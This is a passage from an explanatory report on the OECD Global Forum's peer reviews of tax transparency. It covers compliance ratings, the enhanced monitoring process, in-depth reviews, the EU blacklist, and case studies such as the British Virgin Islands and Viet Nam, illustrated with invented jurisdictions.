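| November 2024, second round | 124 | 89% | 9.5% | 1.5% |
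| July 2026, second round | 135 | 91% | 6% | 3% |

In 2013 the Global Forum rated 18 jurisdictions Compliant, 26 Largely Compliant, two Partially Compliant and four Non-Compliant, according to the OECD announcement reprinted in TaxLive's *OECD Global Forum moves towards automatic exchange of tax information and transparency*. Austria and Turkey were Partially Compliant, and the British Virgin Islands, Cyprus, Luxembourg and the Seychelles were Non-Compliant.

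These first results made overall compliance look better than it was. Another 14 jurisdictions had no rating, most of them because their laws were too weak for a review of practice. Including them lowers the share with a satisfactory rating from 88% to 69%. The rated group also included many countries with long experience of exchanging information. Sixteen of the 18 jurisdictions rated Compliant had gone through a combined review, which the forum then used mainly for such countries.

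The OECD reported that 22 jurisdictions were Compliant and 77 Largely Compliant by the end of the first round. The Compliant share had fallen from 36% to 19% as the forum rated newer and less experienced members. Twelve jurisdictions were Partially Compliant and five were Non-Compliant, three of those five because they had never qualified for a review of practice. All four jurisdictions with the lowest rating in 2013, including Luxembourg and the British Virgin Islands, had since moved up to Largely Compliant, the same overall rating as Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

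The percentages for the two rounds are not directly comparable, because the second round includes the stricter test on beneficial ownership. Australia and Canada fell from Compliant in the first round to Largely Compliant in the first batch of the second, according to Austaxpolicy. Mauritius rose from Largely Compliant to Compliant. A lower rating in the second round may mean that a jurisdiction's compliance has worsened or that the forum now requires more, and readers need the jurisdiction's review report to tell which.

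In July 2026 the OECD reported that 91% of 135 jurisdictions, or about 123, were Compliant or Largely Compliant. About eight were Partially Compliant and four Non-Compliant. The three newest reports rated the Cook Islands, Namibia and Tanzania as Largely Compliant. The 91% figure combines jurisdictions with no material deficiency in any element and jurisdictions with several, so it does not show how many fully meet the standard.

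Ownership information is the most common weak point. It was the only element on which fewer than half of the first 50 jurisdictions were fully Compliant in 2013, although at least 80% were Largely Compliant or better. Almost 60% were fully Compliant on the speed of their answers, and all 50 were Compliant on bank records. A bank has to know what is in its customers' accounts to do business, but a shell company can operate without anyone in the jurisdiction knowing who owns it.

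The nine reports that the forum published in November 2024 also all recommended some improvement in information on beneficial owners. Senegal, like Montenegro, had set up a register that was not yet complete. Colombia's register was so new that reviewers recommended monitoring it. In the July 2026 reports, Namibia and Tanzania had gaps in their rules on nominees, and all three jurisdictions reviewed needed to improve supervision. Accounting records are another frequent problem, particularly for companies that are inactive, do not file tax returns or no longer exist.

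Countries can also become slower to answer requests after a good review. Senegal and Uganda kept their Largely Compliant ratings in 2024, although reviewers found that they were answering partners more slowly. Even the perfect record on bank information ended under the stricter terms. The only recommendation Rwanda received in 2024 was to make sure that information on the beneficial owners of bank accounts was always up to date.

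## Follow-up after a review

A rating describes a jurisdiction's performance over a period that ended before its report came out. If Sandholm's only official experienced in handling foreign requests retires a month after publication, Norland may wait longer and longer for answers while Sandholm is still rated Largely Compliant. Sandholm could also fix its company law the following spring and keep its old, lower rating for years. The forum therefore follows up on its reviews, and in January 2025 it changed how it does so.

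### Follow-up until 2024

Under the old system, each jurisdiction assessed its own progress on the recommendations it had received and reported to the Peer Review Group once a year. From 2021, other members could comment on their exchanges with that jurisdiction. The group could issue a further recommendation, or let a jurisdiction stop reporting on its in-box recommendations once it had dealt with them, as the group did for Denmark and Liechtenstein.

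To get a better rating, a jurisdiction needed a supplementary review, which produced a new report. It could normally ask for this review if at least a year had passed since its last report and it had made significant improvements. The group could also launch one if there were signs of backsliding, the forum's term for going back on commitments to the standard.

The yearly self-assessment was the weak point, because governments had a reason to overstate their own progress. If reviewers had told Sandholm to inspect the law firms that hold shares for clients, Sandholm could report that it had "launched a supervision programme" whether it had carried out 200 inspections or written a single memo. The officials who wrote the report might also be the ones whose work the reviewers had criticised. Partners could contradict a false claim about response times, but they submitted only 150 comments in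 total in 2021, and they could not see from abroad whether anyone inspected law firms.

The old process also seems to have produced few new recommendations. According to the OECD's June 2026 monitoring report, none of the first 39 jurisdictions to complete the new process had received a recommendation through the old one. Under the new process, 14 of them received 23 recommendations in total. The comparison is a little unfair, since 13 of the 23 are only recommendations to show that a recently amended law works in practice.

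### Why the forum plans no third round

The forum spent 2019 to 2021 considering what should follow the second round. Its members wanted to keep checking that jurisdictions maintained their efforts, to deal with new problems quickly, and to keep a rigorous review available for cases that needed one. A third full round would have been rigorous but slow. The second began in 2016 and is still not finished, so a third could easily take another ten years.

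Reviewing every jurisdiction in detail would also have spent much of the forum's effort on those with few serious problems, since about nine in ten already have one of the top two ratings. The OECD handbook gives efficiency as the main reason for the decision. The forum now monitors everyone lightly and reserves detailed reviews for jurisdictions where something has changed or where a needed change has not been made.

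A drawback of the new system is that much of the detailed evidence will become outdated. Nearly all the jurisdictions in the first monitoring group had second-round reviews that began before the end of 2019. Unless a jurisdiction has been reassessed since, the evidence about its practice comes mostly from before 2020, and no team has to visit it again. The forum will review the new system after four years, and it has ruled out a third round only "for now".

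### Enhanced monitoring, step by step

Enhanced monitoring is the routine check that applies to every jurisdiction with a full second-round rating. A monitoring round normally lasts two years, and the forum examines one group of jurisdictions in the first year and the rest in the second. The first monitoring round will take three years, from 2025 to 2027.

If Sandholm's turn comes in 2030, the process begins in November 2029, when the secretariat asks other members about their exchanges with Sandholm. They have 12 weeks to answer and may decline. The questions cover 2028 and 2029. Successive rounds leave no period uncovered, so Sandholm could not neglect its partners unobserved between rounds.

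The secretariat passes the comments to Sandholm, which has six weeks, from mid-February to the end of March, to complete its self-assessment. The form already contains the recommendations Sandholm received and its previous responses to them, which makes it awkward to present an old initiative as new. Sandholm must also supply figures on its requests and response times, describe any relevant new laws or procedures, and respond to its partners' criticisms.

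For each recommendation, Sandholm chooses one of three status labels. The examples concern the recommendation to inspect law firms.

| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully addressed | Sandholm has completed everything necessary to correct the problem | Inspectors have visited the firms and fined offenders, and Sandholm has the figures |
| In the process of being addressed | Sandholm has taken substantive action but has more to do | The first inspections have taken place |
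| Not addressed | Sandholm has done nothing or taken only preliminary steps | Officials have consulted the bar association |

Under the last definition, a recommendation is still "not addressed" after a year of meetings alone, even though governments often describe consultations as progress.

Sandholm only proposes the status labels. The secretariat checks Sandholm's account, asks questions and drafts a report, and the Peer Review and Monitoring Group then decides the status of each recommendation. As in a full review, no single member can veto the decision.

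This makes it harder for a government to overstate its progress, but the forum still relies heavily on what the government tells it. The secretariat works from documents, and nobody visits Sandholm. The group acknowledges this by normally calling a solved problem "considered provisionally addressed", and it expects updated evidence if the jurisdiction later asks to stop reporting altogether or wants a better rating. It drops the word "provisionally" only after examining a detailed report more closely, and even then its conclusion stands only until a peer review. The group can also decide that a recommendation is no longer important enough to pursue.

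### The Assessment Panel

Some decisions go first to an Assessment Panel of about ten experts, each from a different member jurisdiction. They serve in a personal capacity for at least one full round and do not take part in cases that concern their own jurisdictions. The Peer Review and Monitoring Group set up the first panel, with 11 experts, in October 2024.

The panel gives its view when the group may have to take action against a jurisdiction, when a partner's complaint may point to a wider problem, and when a jurisdiction wants to stop reporting because it has dealt with all its in-box recommendations. The panel has about four weeks to respond, and it can question both the jurisdiction and any partner that complained. The group makes the final decision.

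Complaints need sorting because many concern only two authorities. If Norland's emails to Sandholm keep bouncing, the two offices can fix the address themselves, but the forum needs to know if Sandholm has begun to answer everyone late. If Sandholm insists that the delay is a private matter between it and Norland, and Norland disagrees, the secretariat must refer the question to the panel.

### From a reminder to a lower rating

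The forum's response depends on how long a problem has lasted and whether the jurisdiction is making progress or getting worse.

| Situation | What the forum can do |
|---|---|
| **Partial progress:** a recommendation has been open for three years or less, or a jurisdiction has changed its law and now has to apply it | Urge further progress before the next report in two years |
| **Inadequate progress:** a recommendation has been open for more than three years without further material progress | Require a schedule for completing the work, and yearly updates |
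| **Persistent lack of progress:** the problem remains after an earlier monitoring report called for action | Lower the rating, or launch an in-depth review if the effect on the rating is unclear |
| **Backsliding** | Recommend an immediate remedy and require yearly updates, or launch an in-depth review |
| **A partner's complaint points to a wider problem** | Recommend a remedy, or launch an in-depth review |

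The first three rows are successive steps that take years to complete. Suppose Sandholm's report comes out in 2028 and Sandholm ignores a recommendation. In 2030 the forum would urge it to act. By 2032 the recommendation would have been open for four years, and the forum could demand a schedule and yearly updates. It could then lower Sandholm's rating in 2034. The rules might allow the lower rating in 2032 if the group treated the 2030 reminder as the earlier call for action, but the wording is unclear on this point.

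A government that makes a little progress each round could take even longer, because the stricter steps apply only if there has been no further material progress. Sandholm might draft a bill in one round, send it to parliament in the next and pass it in a third. The group can weigh how important a recommendation is and how long it has been open, but to apply the stricter steps it would have to decide that such slow movement was not material progress.

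Monitoring can lower a rating but never raise one. The forum reasons that a change of rating should rest on evidence as good as the evidence behind the original, which usually means a visit. It makes an exception and downgrades a jurisdiction from documents alone only in severe cases where the effect of doing nothing is clear.

### In-depth reviews

The in-depth review replaced the supplementary review and can change any determination or rating. It mostly follows the same procedure as a full review, usually including a visit. Assessors focus on what has changed since the last review and can rely on the earlier findings for the rest.

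If Sandholm wants a better rating, it has to request an in-depth review and show that its overall rating is likely to improve or that at least one element is likely to be upgraded to Largely Compliant or Compliant. At least a year should normally have passed since its last review, so that there is some practice to assess. The Peer Review and Monitoring Group must approve the request.

Asking carries some risk, because the assessors may look beyond the improvements Sandholm wants them to see. They might confirm that its ownership records are better but also find that it now takes twice as long to answer letters.

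The group can also impose an in-depth review because of backsliding, persistent lack of progress or a wider problem reported by a partner. The information may come from outside the monitoring process, such as from an FATF report. The group needs only "substantial doubt" that the old rating is still accurate, not certainty that the rating will change.

If a jurisdiction has only changed its law and the change is simple, such as the removal of an exemption, the secretariat can reassess the legal framework without sending a team. Sandholm could get its rules on ownership records upgraded from Needs Improvement to In Place this way, but its rating would stay the same until assessors examined whether companies followed the new rules.

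The forum still regularly reassesses jurisdictions. In January 2026 it published a new report rating Seychelles, which had been Non-Compliant in 2013, as Largely Compliant, according to Seychelles Nation's *Global Forum re-rates Seychelles as largely compliant* (2026). Two of the eight reports the OECD announced that April were also reassessments. When Ghana successfully requested an in-depth review during the first monitoring round, the forum took it out of monitoring so that it would not face both processes at once.

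### Thematic reviews

A thematic review examines one issue in many jurisdictions, normally all the forum's members and any relevant non-members. The forum can use one when many jurisdictions have struggled with the same requirement or when their systems were too new to judge at their last reviews. It can also use one to test compliance with a revised requirement without starting a new round, or to review a new standard.

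Another possible reason for a thematic review is inconsistency between earlier reports. If reviewers accepted weak rules on nominee shareholders in one jurisdiction in 2018 but criticised the same rules in another in 2023, a thematic review could apply one test to both. Without it, the lenient 2018 finding might stand indefinitely, since there is no third round of reviews to correct it.

Any member can propose a theme, and proposals can also come from the secretariat's work or outside studies. The Peer Review and Monitoring Group must approve the theme and the whole forum must adopt it, both by consensus. The group then writes the requirements, the procedure and the assessment criteria. It may give jurisdictions time to prepare, and it decides whether documents are enough or assessors need to visit.

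A thematic review can produce new recommendations and change old ones. It can also change the determinations and ratings of the elements it covers, and even overall ratings, but only if the group decides to allow this when it approves the criteria. Without this rule, members might agree to a review they thought was only a study and then have their ratings lowered.

The forum does not expect to conduct thematic reviews often. When it adopted the rules in 2023, it allowed that it might not complete any in the first four years. An obvious subject for one is companies that have stopped operating or filing returns but still exist in law. They can hold assets abroad while nobody in their home jurisdiction keeps track of their owners or accounts. In the monitoring results so far, eight jurisdictions had a total of 16 recommendations about such companies and had fully addressed none of them.

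### What the first monitoring reports found

The forum published its first monitoring report, covering 25 jurisdictions, in December 2025 and added 14 more on 19 June 2026. It does not plan to start on the second group until 2027. The figures below come from the OECD's June update and mostly concern in-box recommendations, the more serious kind.

| Result | Number | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictions with a finished report | 39 | 81 covered in the first group |
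| Recommendations addressed, mostly provisionally or subject to a later peer review | 69 (32%) | 217 made to the 39 jurisdictions |
| Recommendations in the process of being addressed | 111 (51%) | 217 |
| Recommendations not addressed | 29 (13%) | 217 |
| Recommendations no longer important enough to pursue | 8 (4%) | 217 |
| Recommendations under closer follow-up because of slow progress | 17 (8%) | 217 |
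| Jurisdictions that received new recommendations | 14 | 39 |

The system covered 176 jurisdictions in June 2026, including three non-members, and divided them into two groups of 88. Seven jurisdictions in the first group are missing from the round. Nepal and Sierra Leone are new and have not been reviewed, four others (including Ghana and Seychelles) were undergoing or due for a reassessment, and the forum has excluded Russia. Ukraine, one of the remaining 81, has had only its law reviewed and will receive private feedback instead of a published report.

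The 39 finished cases are probably easier than the rest. They had 217 recommendations in total, an average of between five and six each, while the other 42 jurisdictions in the first group have 440, an average of more than ten each. The share of recommendations addressed could therefore fall as the forum publishes the remaining reports. It plans to finish those reports by the end of 2026, because it allowed two years for the first group instead of the usual one. In June 2026 it still had 41 to publish, more than a year after the jurisdictions had submitted their self-assessments.

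Jurisdictions made more progress on changing their laws than on applying them. They had addressed 28 of 76 recommendations about legal rules (37%) and 41 of 141 about practice (29%). After accepting the 28 legal changes, the forum issued 13 new recommendations for jurisdictions to show that the amended rules worked. Another ten new recommendations concerned further legal gaps, backsliding and wider problems that partners had reported. Together with the 140 old recommendations that remain open, these 23 leave the 39 jurisdictions with 163 to address, only a quarter fewer than they started with.

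Beneficial ownership accounts for much of the backlog. It was the subject of 99 of the 217 recommendations, of which jurisdictions had addressed 25, mostly by changing their laws. A government can set up a register of owners fairly quickly, but it then has to get companies to fill it in and check that their entries are true.

The forum presents Austria's register as an example of satisfactory implementation. Austria set up the register in 2018, and it now covers 96% of the country's companies and other legal entities and arrangements. They must check their entries at least once a year and report any known change within four weeks. Banks and others with duties under anti-money-laundering law must report discrepancies, and an automated system selects entries for officials to review each month.

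Ten of the 39 jurisdictions had at least one of the 17 recommendations under closer follow-up. They include Greece, Japan, Korea, New Zealand and the United States, so slow progress is not confined to small financial centres. All ten must submit a schedule and report every year. The forum has not yet lowered the rating of any of the 39 jurisdictions or ordered an in-depth review, so nobody knows how willing it will be to use its strongest powers.

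### What partners reported

The forum received 803 comments on the jurisdictions in the first group, up from 150 in 2021. They came from 53 members, 17 of which had never commented before.

Of the 803 comments, 405 concerned the 39 jurisdictions with finished reports. In 70% of those, the partner was generally satisfied, and in another 17% the two authorities had not exchanged any information during the period. The remaining 13%, or 53 comments, raised at least one matter that needed an answer. The authorities settled 36 matters between themselves, mostly communication problems with technical causes. According to the OECD's summary, some partners had trouble even contacting the right office. Inviting comments can evidently lead two offices to solve a problem that neither had raised before.

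Partners' 405 comments revealed a wider problem in only five cases. Andorra, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands had become slower to answer since their reviews, a decline that their existing ratings could not show. France had not clarified its own requests promptly when a partner asked. The forum told Ireland to supply information once a partner has explained its foreseeable relevance.

The 39 jurisdictions received 18,493 requests in 2023 and 2024. On average, they answered 70% within 90 days and another 14% within six months. The OECD's *New Global Forum report highlights global progress on transparency* (2026) describes the combined 84% as in line with the standard. Element C.5 also requires an authority that cannot answer within 90 days to explain why. The jurisdictions did so in only 74% of cases. If these averages hold for all the requests, about one in 13 requests received neither an answer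 nor an explanation within 90 days.

### The British Virgin Islands, 2013 to 2025

The British Virgin Islands (BVI), a British territory in the Caribbean that registers companies for clients worldwide, was reviewed in both the first and second rounds and reassessed after each.

| Date | Type of review | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | First rating | Non-Compliant |
| 2015 | Supplementary review | Largely Compliant |
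| November 2022 | Full second-round review | Partially Compliant |
| March 2025 | Supplementary review | Partially Compliant |

The British Virgin Islands (BVI) moved up two grades within about two years of its first rating. The BVI government's announcement, published by Hedgeweek, said the reviewers had commended the quality of its answers and their timeliness given the number of requests. Although a government can be expected to quote praise of itself, better handling of requests was probably a large part of the improvement, because officials can speed up their answers much sooner than they can get thousands of companies to keep proper records.

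The Largely Compliant rating then stood for about seven years, until the forum lowered it to Partially Compliant in its full second-round review in 2022. The main weaknesses seem to have been problems with accounting records and incomplete answers, because reviewers found in the 2025 reassessment that these had continued.

The BVI could have received the lower rating without performing any worse than in 2015, because the stricter 2016 terms expressly require a jurisdiction to enforce its rules on accounting records. If its answers did become less complete, partners probably noticed well before 2022, but they had no regular way to report it to the forum until 2021.

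The 2025 review came a little over two years later. According to RegFollower, the BVI had begun to act on the forum's recommendations and had changed its legislation on accounting information. But some of the main changes were not yet in operation, and the authorities had not supervised or enforced either the old duties or the new ones. They still had trouble giving partners complete information. The forum decided that the BVI's progress was not enough for an upgrade.

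A self-assessment listing the new legislation would have been accurate but would have made the BVI's progress look greater than it was. The reviewers reached a different conclusion because they also asked whether anyone was enforcing the rules. This is the strongest argument for keeping a full reassessment available alongside the lighter monitoring.

If enhanced monitoring had existed in 2015, partners could have reported every two years on incomplete answers to their requests, and the forum might have acted on these reports by about 2018. The lack of supervision would have been harder to detect, because a foreign tax authority finds out that a BVI company has kept no accounts only when it requests them for a case.

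## Consequences of poor ratings and effects on conduct

The worst thing the forum itself can do to Sandholm is publish a low rating. Governments can do more, and the G20 and the European Union have used the forum's ratings to decide which jurisdictions to threaten. A gap in Sandholm's company law can therefore raise the cost of a loan from a Sandholm lender to a company in Luxembourg.

Jurisdictions that changed their laws after a poor rating are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to tell whether the rating caused the changes and whether tax evaders responded.

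### The G20's deadline of July 2017

In April 2016, the month the Panama Papers appeared, G20 finance ministers wanted every jurisdiction to "upgrade their Global Forum rating to a satisfactory level" before the leaders' summit in July 2017. They also asked the OECD for objective criteria for a list of non-cooperative jurisdictions. The new list would depend partly on what reviewers had found, unlike the 2009 test, which required 12 signed agreements.

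The OECD proposed three criteria for listing jurisdictions, and G20 leaders endorsed them that September, according to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The criteria were a rating of at least Largely Compliant, a commitment to automatic exchange where this was required, and a signature on the multilateral tax convention or an equivalent. A jurisdiction would be listed if it failed two of the three. It would also be listed if it was rated Non-Compliant or was stuck in Phase 1 without a rating.

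If rated Partially Compliant, Sandholm could stay off the list by signing the convention and promising automatic exchange, but these steps would not keep it off if it were rated Non-Compliant.

A full review was too slow for the deadline, so in November 2016 the forum adopted a fast-track procedure at its plenary in Tbilisi. Jurisdictions could apply until mid-April 2017 if they had one of the two lowest ratings or had been held in Phase 1 without a rating. The secretariat asked other members about their experience, examined the applicant's evidence and drafted a report. The Peer Review Group and then the whole forum had to agree.

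The test was easier than a full review. An applicant had to show only that an upgrade was "likely", and the forum applied the 2010 terms of reference, so nobody checked whether the applicant could identify beneficial owners. The forum announced the results but did not publish the reports, so outsiders could not judge its reasoning. However, the forum moved each successful applicant's full second-round review forward to the second half of 2017, where the applicant would soon face the stricter test.

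Fifteen jurisdictions went through the procedure. The Express Tribune's *Enhancing tax transparency* lists the results.

| Result | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Provisionally Largely Compliant | Andorra, Antigua and Barbuda, Costa Rica, Dominica, Dominican Republic, Guatemala, Lebanon, Micronesia, Nauru, Panama, Samoa, United Arab Emirates, Vanuatu |
| Provisionally Partially Compliant | Marshall Islands |
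| No upgrade from Non-Compliant | Trinidad and Tobago |

Only Trinidad and Tobago ended up on the OECD's list. The Marshall Islands presumably escaped because it met the other two criteria.

The OECD's head told G20 leaders that 17 jurisdictions had earned better ratings since April 2016 and that 31 countries had committed to joining the convention (OECD (2017)). *Empty OECD tax haven blacklist undermines progress* (2017), from the campaign group Tax Justice Network, called the OECD's blacklist a "meaningless gesture" and objected to the praise for exchange on request, which it considered inferior to automatic exchange.

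The list may have had only one jurisdiction on it because the threat of listing worked or because the test was too easy, and the ratings are consistent with both explanations. According to the OECD's *Global Forum Annual Report 2017* (2017), 112 of 119 jurisdictions (94%) had a satisfactory rating. Thirteen of those ratings were provisional, and excluding them from the satisfactory total would lower the share to 83%.

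Some of the provisional upgrades did not last. Panama and Antigua and Barbuda were both rated Partially Compliant when the forum reviewed them fully in the second round. The full reviews also covered beneficial ownership, so these ratings do not prove that the forum was wrong in 2017. But a government that passed the fast-track process had not shown that it could meet the standard already in force for new reviews.

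### The EU's blacklist

The EU published its own list in December 2017. It covers only countries and territories outside the EU and has two parts. Annex I, usually called the blacklist, names jurisdictions that the EU considers non-cooperative. Annex II, the grey list, names those that have promised reforms or are waiting for an assessment.

Exchange on request is one of several criteria. Others concern automatic exchange, harmful tax breaks and companies that book profits where they do no real business. For exchange on request, the EU relies on the forum's overall rating instead of carrying out its own assessment. The Council of the EU's *Code of Conduct Group (Business Taxation)* (2024) sets out the rule that has applied since 2025.

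| Forum's overall rating | Response of the EU |
|---|---|
| Compliant or Largely Compliant | The jurisdiction meets the criterion |
| Partially Compliant | The EU asks it to correct the problems and request an in-depth review within 18 months; if it promises this at a high political level, it goes on the grey list |
| Non-Compliant | It goes on the blacklist automatically |

The EU used to be harsher on jurisdictions rated Partially Compliant. It put Anguilla and Panama straight on the blacklist after they received that rating, but in 2025 it offered them the same 18 months "to ensure a level playing field", according to the Council of the EU's *Code of Conduct Group report to the Council on the update* (2025). Both made the promise, but they stayed on the blacklist because they also failed other criteria.

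The EU also planned to look at the forum's monitoring reports from 2025 when a jurisdiction had made no progress for a long time or had gone backwards. A jurisdiction might take a letter from the EU more seriously than a reminder from the forum, which can take years to lower a rating.

The rule makes the line between Largely Compliant and Partially Compliant more important than the forum's guidance did. Sandholm and Westholm, the invented neighbours that differ mainly in how quickly they answer requests, would fall on opposite sides of it. Only Westholm would have to make a political commitment to the EU and undergo another review. Westholm therefore has a strong reason to contest its rating for speed, and assessors know that one more Partially Compliant element could do a fellow member far more harm than embarrassment.

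### What a place on the list costs

The main direct consequence of being on the EU list is the loss of financing from the European Fund for Sustainable Development, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes updated* (2026). EU rules also aim to stop development and investment money from passing through companies in listed jurisdictions (EY, 2026). Suppose investors have set up a company in Sandholm to finance solar plants in several African countries. If Sandholm is blacklisted, the company may have to move before it can receive EU money, even if all the plants are elsewhere.

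National tax measures can affect many more businesses. In December 2019, EU finance ministers recommended that each member state apply at least one of four measures from 2021:

- refuse tax deductions for payments to listed jurisdictions;
- charge additional or higher withholding tax on such payments;
- apply controlled foreign company rules, which tax a parent company on its subsidiary's profits;
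- limit the tax exemption for dividends from subsidiaries there.

*EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes confirmed* (Dimitrova and Bentley, 2025) discusses Luxembourg's rules restricting deductions for interest and royalties. If a company pays a Sandholm lender EUR 1 million a year in interest and loses the deduction, it owes another EUR 250,000 a year in tax at a 25% rate. It will probably look for a lender elsewhere.

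Listing also affects reporting duties. A link to a blacklisted jurisdiction can help determine whether a cross-border tax arrangement must be disclosed to the authorities. Multinationals subject to the EU's public reporting rules must give separate figures for each jurisdiction on either the blacklist or the grey list.

These measures mostly affect private businesses, including ones with nothing to hide, and put pressure on the government through lost trade and complaints from its own financial industry. They should work best against a place like Sandholm, which depends on business from foreign companies, and less well against a jurisdiction that has little such business to lose.

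Trinidad and Tobago's case shows that blacklisting can be slow to work. The OECD's and EU's lists together took about eight years to produce a satisfactory rating. The country had some reason to care about its reputation, since it had joined the forum in 2011 because it intended to establish an international financial centre, according to Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Tax haven hell*. The EU blacklisted it in December 2017, partly because it had not promised to address its Non-Compliant rating. It was rated Largely Compliant only in July 2025 (Council of the EU, 2025), and it left the EU blacklist in February 2026 after fixing a separate problem with automatic exchange.

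### Viet Nam, November 2025 to October 2026

Viet Nam's case moved much faster. The forum rated the country Non-Compliant in a report published on 10 November 2025, and under its own rule the EU automatically blacklisted it at the next update, on 17 February 2026. The Council of the EU's *Code of Conduct Group report to the Council on the update* (2026) gives no other reason for the listing. Viet Nam also had shortcomings in the reporting of multinationals' profits, but it had already promised to correct them.

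Five days later, a Vietnamese foreign ministry spokesperson said the government was drafting and implementing a national action plan on the forum's recommendations, according to the Hanoi Times. In July the forum's secretariat spent five days in the country advising officials. The OECD's *Global Forum supports Viet Nam in strengthening its framework* (2026) reports that the country adopted two significant reforms to make information on beneficial owners more available.

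On 9 October the EU moved Viet Nam from its tax blacklist to its grey list. By then Viet Nam had carried out reforms and the Global Forum had agreed to review it again, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tax blacklist shrinks as Panama and Vietnam exit after reforms* (2026). A spokesperson credited Viet Nam's efforts on its laws, policies and enforcement (Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam welcomes EU decision to remove it from tax blacklist* (2026)).

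Given the sequence, the rating and the listing probably prompted at least some of the reforms. But Viet Nam left the blacklist before it had a new rating. The OECD had found that long delays and weak protection of partners' information "fundamentally affected" exchange. The two reforms it reported in July concern ownership records. They may be very useful, but they do not by themselves speed up replies to partners' requests, and only the new review can establish whether partners now receive better service.

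The EU likewise took Antigua and Barbuda off its blacklist in October 2024, after the forum agreed to reassess it and 15 months before its rating improved. Delisting this early has a reasonable purpose, since a government that has already changed its law should not have to wait a year or more for assessors to confirm the change. The forum also grants such a review only if an upgrade looks likely. But most of the pressure on the government disappears once the forum agrees to the review, before anyone has tested the new rules.

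Panama left the EU blacklist on the same day as Viet Nam, after more than six years. Like Viet Nam, it had obtained a new review, but it had also reformed a foreign-income tax exemption that the EU considered harmful, so its removal is poor evidence of what the forum's ratings can achieve.

### Changes in the law

The clearest effects are in legislation, because reviewers recommend specific changes and anyone can check whether parliament has made them. According to the OECD's 2017 annual report, the jurisdictions that went through the fast-track had abolished strict bank secrecy and bearer shares, improved access to accounting records, and supervised record keepers more closely. Panama had revised its laws repeatedly to get out of Phase 1, long before the EU had a list.

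The rush to sign treaties in 2009, by contrast, came before the reviews started, so the reviews cannot have caused it. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman 2014) counts more than 300 treaties that tax havens signed between the G20's London summit in April and the end of that year. The havens were responding to the threat of sanctions, and some did as little as they could. Almost a third of the year's treaties were between two havens and did nothing to help the countries that were losing tax.

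The reviews helped to sort the useful treaties from the rest. Tax havens signed 861 new or amended treaties between 2004 and mid-2011. By November 2011, reviewers had found 68% of them compliant and 13% not compliant, and had yet to examine the remaining 19%. Roughly one in six of the treaties they had examined was not compliant, which a count of signatures would not have shown.

The effect of the reviews on later reforms is hard to separate from the effect of the threat of blacklisting. From 2016, a jurisdiction with a poor rating had a list of faults to correct, a deadline and the prospect of being blacklisted. Sandholm's government learned from the review what to change, and the threat gave it a reason to hurry, but neither would necessarily have worked alone.

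In October 2015, Guatemala and Trinidad and Tobago were both rated Non-Compliant, with the same three elements Not in Place, and both then faced the same G20 deadline. By the summer of 2017, Guatemala had a provisional rating of Largely Compliant, while Trinidad and Tobago had not qualified for any upgrade. Two countries are a small sample, but the difference must have come from something other than the rating or the deadline, probably domestic politics or the capacity to draft and pass laws.

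### Help with reforms

Some governments get poor ratings because they lack the staff or expertise to do better. If Sandholm's one competent official has never drafted a rule on beneficial ownership, threatening Sandholm with penalties will not give him the skill. The forum therefore runs a large programme of training and technical assistance, known as capacity building. This assistance, rather than the consequences of a poor rating, may explain many of the reforms that follow a review.

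Before the 2017 deadline, the secretariat held a conference call for possible fast-track applicants and a three-day training course in Paris, and offered to work with each jurisdiction individually. In Viet Nam, its staff met the finance ministry, the tax department, the central bank and the agency for private enterprise. They discussed the progress made since the review and what still had to change, including how officials handle foreign requests. The EU paid for this assistance while it was also punishing Viet Nam for its rating.

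The effect of the assistance depended partly on the reviews, because the advisers worked from the reviewers' recommendations. Without the review, they might not have known that tax officials lacked full power to use their domestic authority for foreign requests. The deputy finance minister might also not have found time to meet the advisers if the country had not been blacklisted.

One way to separate the effect of ratings from the effect of help would be to compare jurisdictions that received the same rating but different amounts of help. The comparison would be misleading if the governments that asked for help were also the most willing to reform, because they might have changed their laws without it, though more slowly or less well.

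The secretariat also both advises a government on how to get a better rating and later drafts the report that proposes its rating. This makes the advice more useful, because the staff know what assessors will look for. But they may find it awkward to report that a reform they recommended has failed. The assessors and the Peer Review and Monitoring Group have to provide the independent check.

### Answers to requests

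A new law matters to Norland only if Norland gets the bank statements from Larkfield. There is much less evidence of change in how often countries share such records, partly because few people kept count before the reviews began.

The United States sent only 894 requests for information under more than 80 tax treaties from 2006 to 2010. In 2008 a single Swiss bank admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Even if each request had concerned a different client of that bank, the requests would have covered fewer than one in twenty of them. Johannesen and Zucman cite these figures to explain why evaders might have seen the treaties as a small risk.

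Countries now appear to request information often. The 39 jurisdictions in the forum's first monitoring reports received more than 18,000 requests in two years. But the American figure covers requests sent by one country, so comparing the two doesn't measure growth. The total would also have risen without the reviews, because automatic exchange gives tax authorities more suspicions to follow up and one group request can now cover many taxpayers.

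Response times are a better measure of what reviews might achieve, because they depend largely on the jurisdiction that receives the request. If Sandholm took a year to answer before its review and takes two months afterwards, the review is a plausible cause, particularly if the assessors had told it to hire more staff. The improvement may not last, as the slower answers from Andorra, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands showed. Regular monitoring will make such changes easier to see, but for most jurisdictions the figures start long after the first review.

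### Money that moved

The treaties and peer reviews are meant to make it harder to hide money from the tax office. Johannesen and Zucman carried out the first statistical study of whether the 2009 treaties did so.

They obtained confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, on how much the residents of each country held in banks in 13 havens, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. Those 13 held about 75% of the deposits in all the havens that report to the BIS. The quarterly figures ran from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. They combined the figures with the dates on which each haven signed a treaty with each country or changed its law so that an existing treaty could be used. They could then see, for example, what happened to French deposits in Switzerland after the two countries amended their treaty in August 2009.

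On average, a treaty reduced those deposits by about 11%. When a country signed a treaty with one haven, its residents' deposits increased in havens with which it had no treaty, and residents generally did not bring the money home. Two years after the campaign began, havens as a group held as much as before, but deposits had shifted from havens with many treaties to those with few.

Suppose Norlanders keep EUR 100 million in Sandholm and nothing in Westholm. Only Sandholm signs a treaty with Norland. If the average effect applies and all the money that leaves Sandholm goes to Westholm, Norlanders then have EUR 89 million in Sandholm and EUR 11 million in Westholm. Norland collects no additional tax, and Westholm gains deposits by refusing to cooperate.

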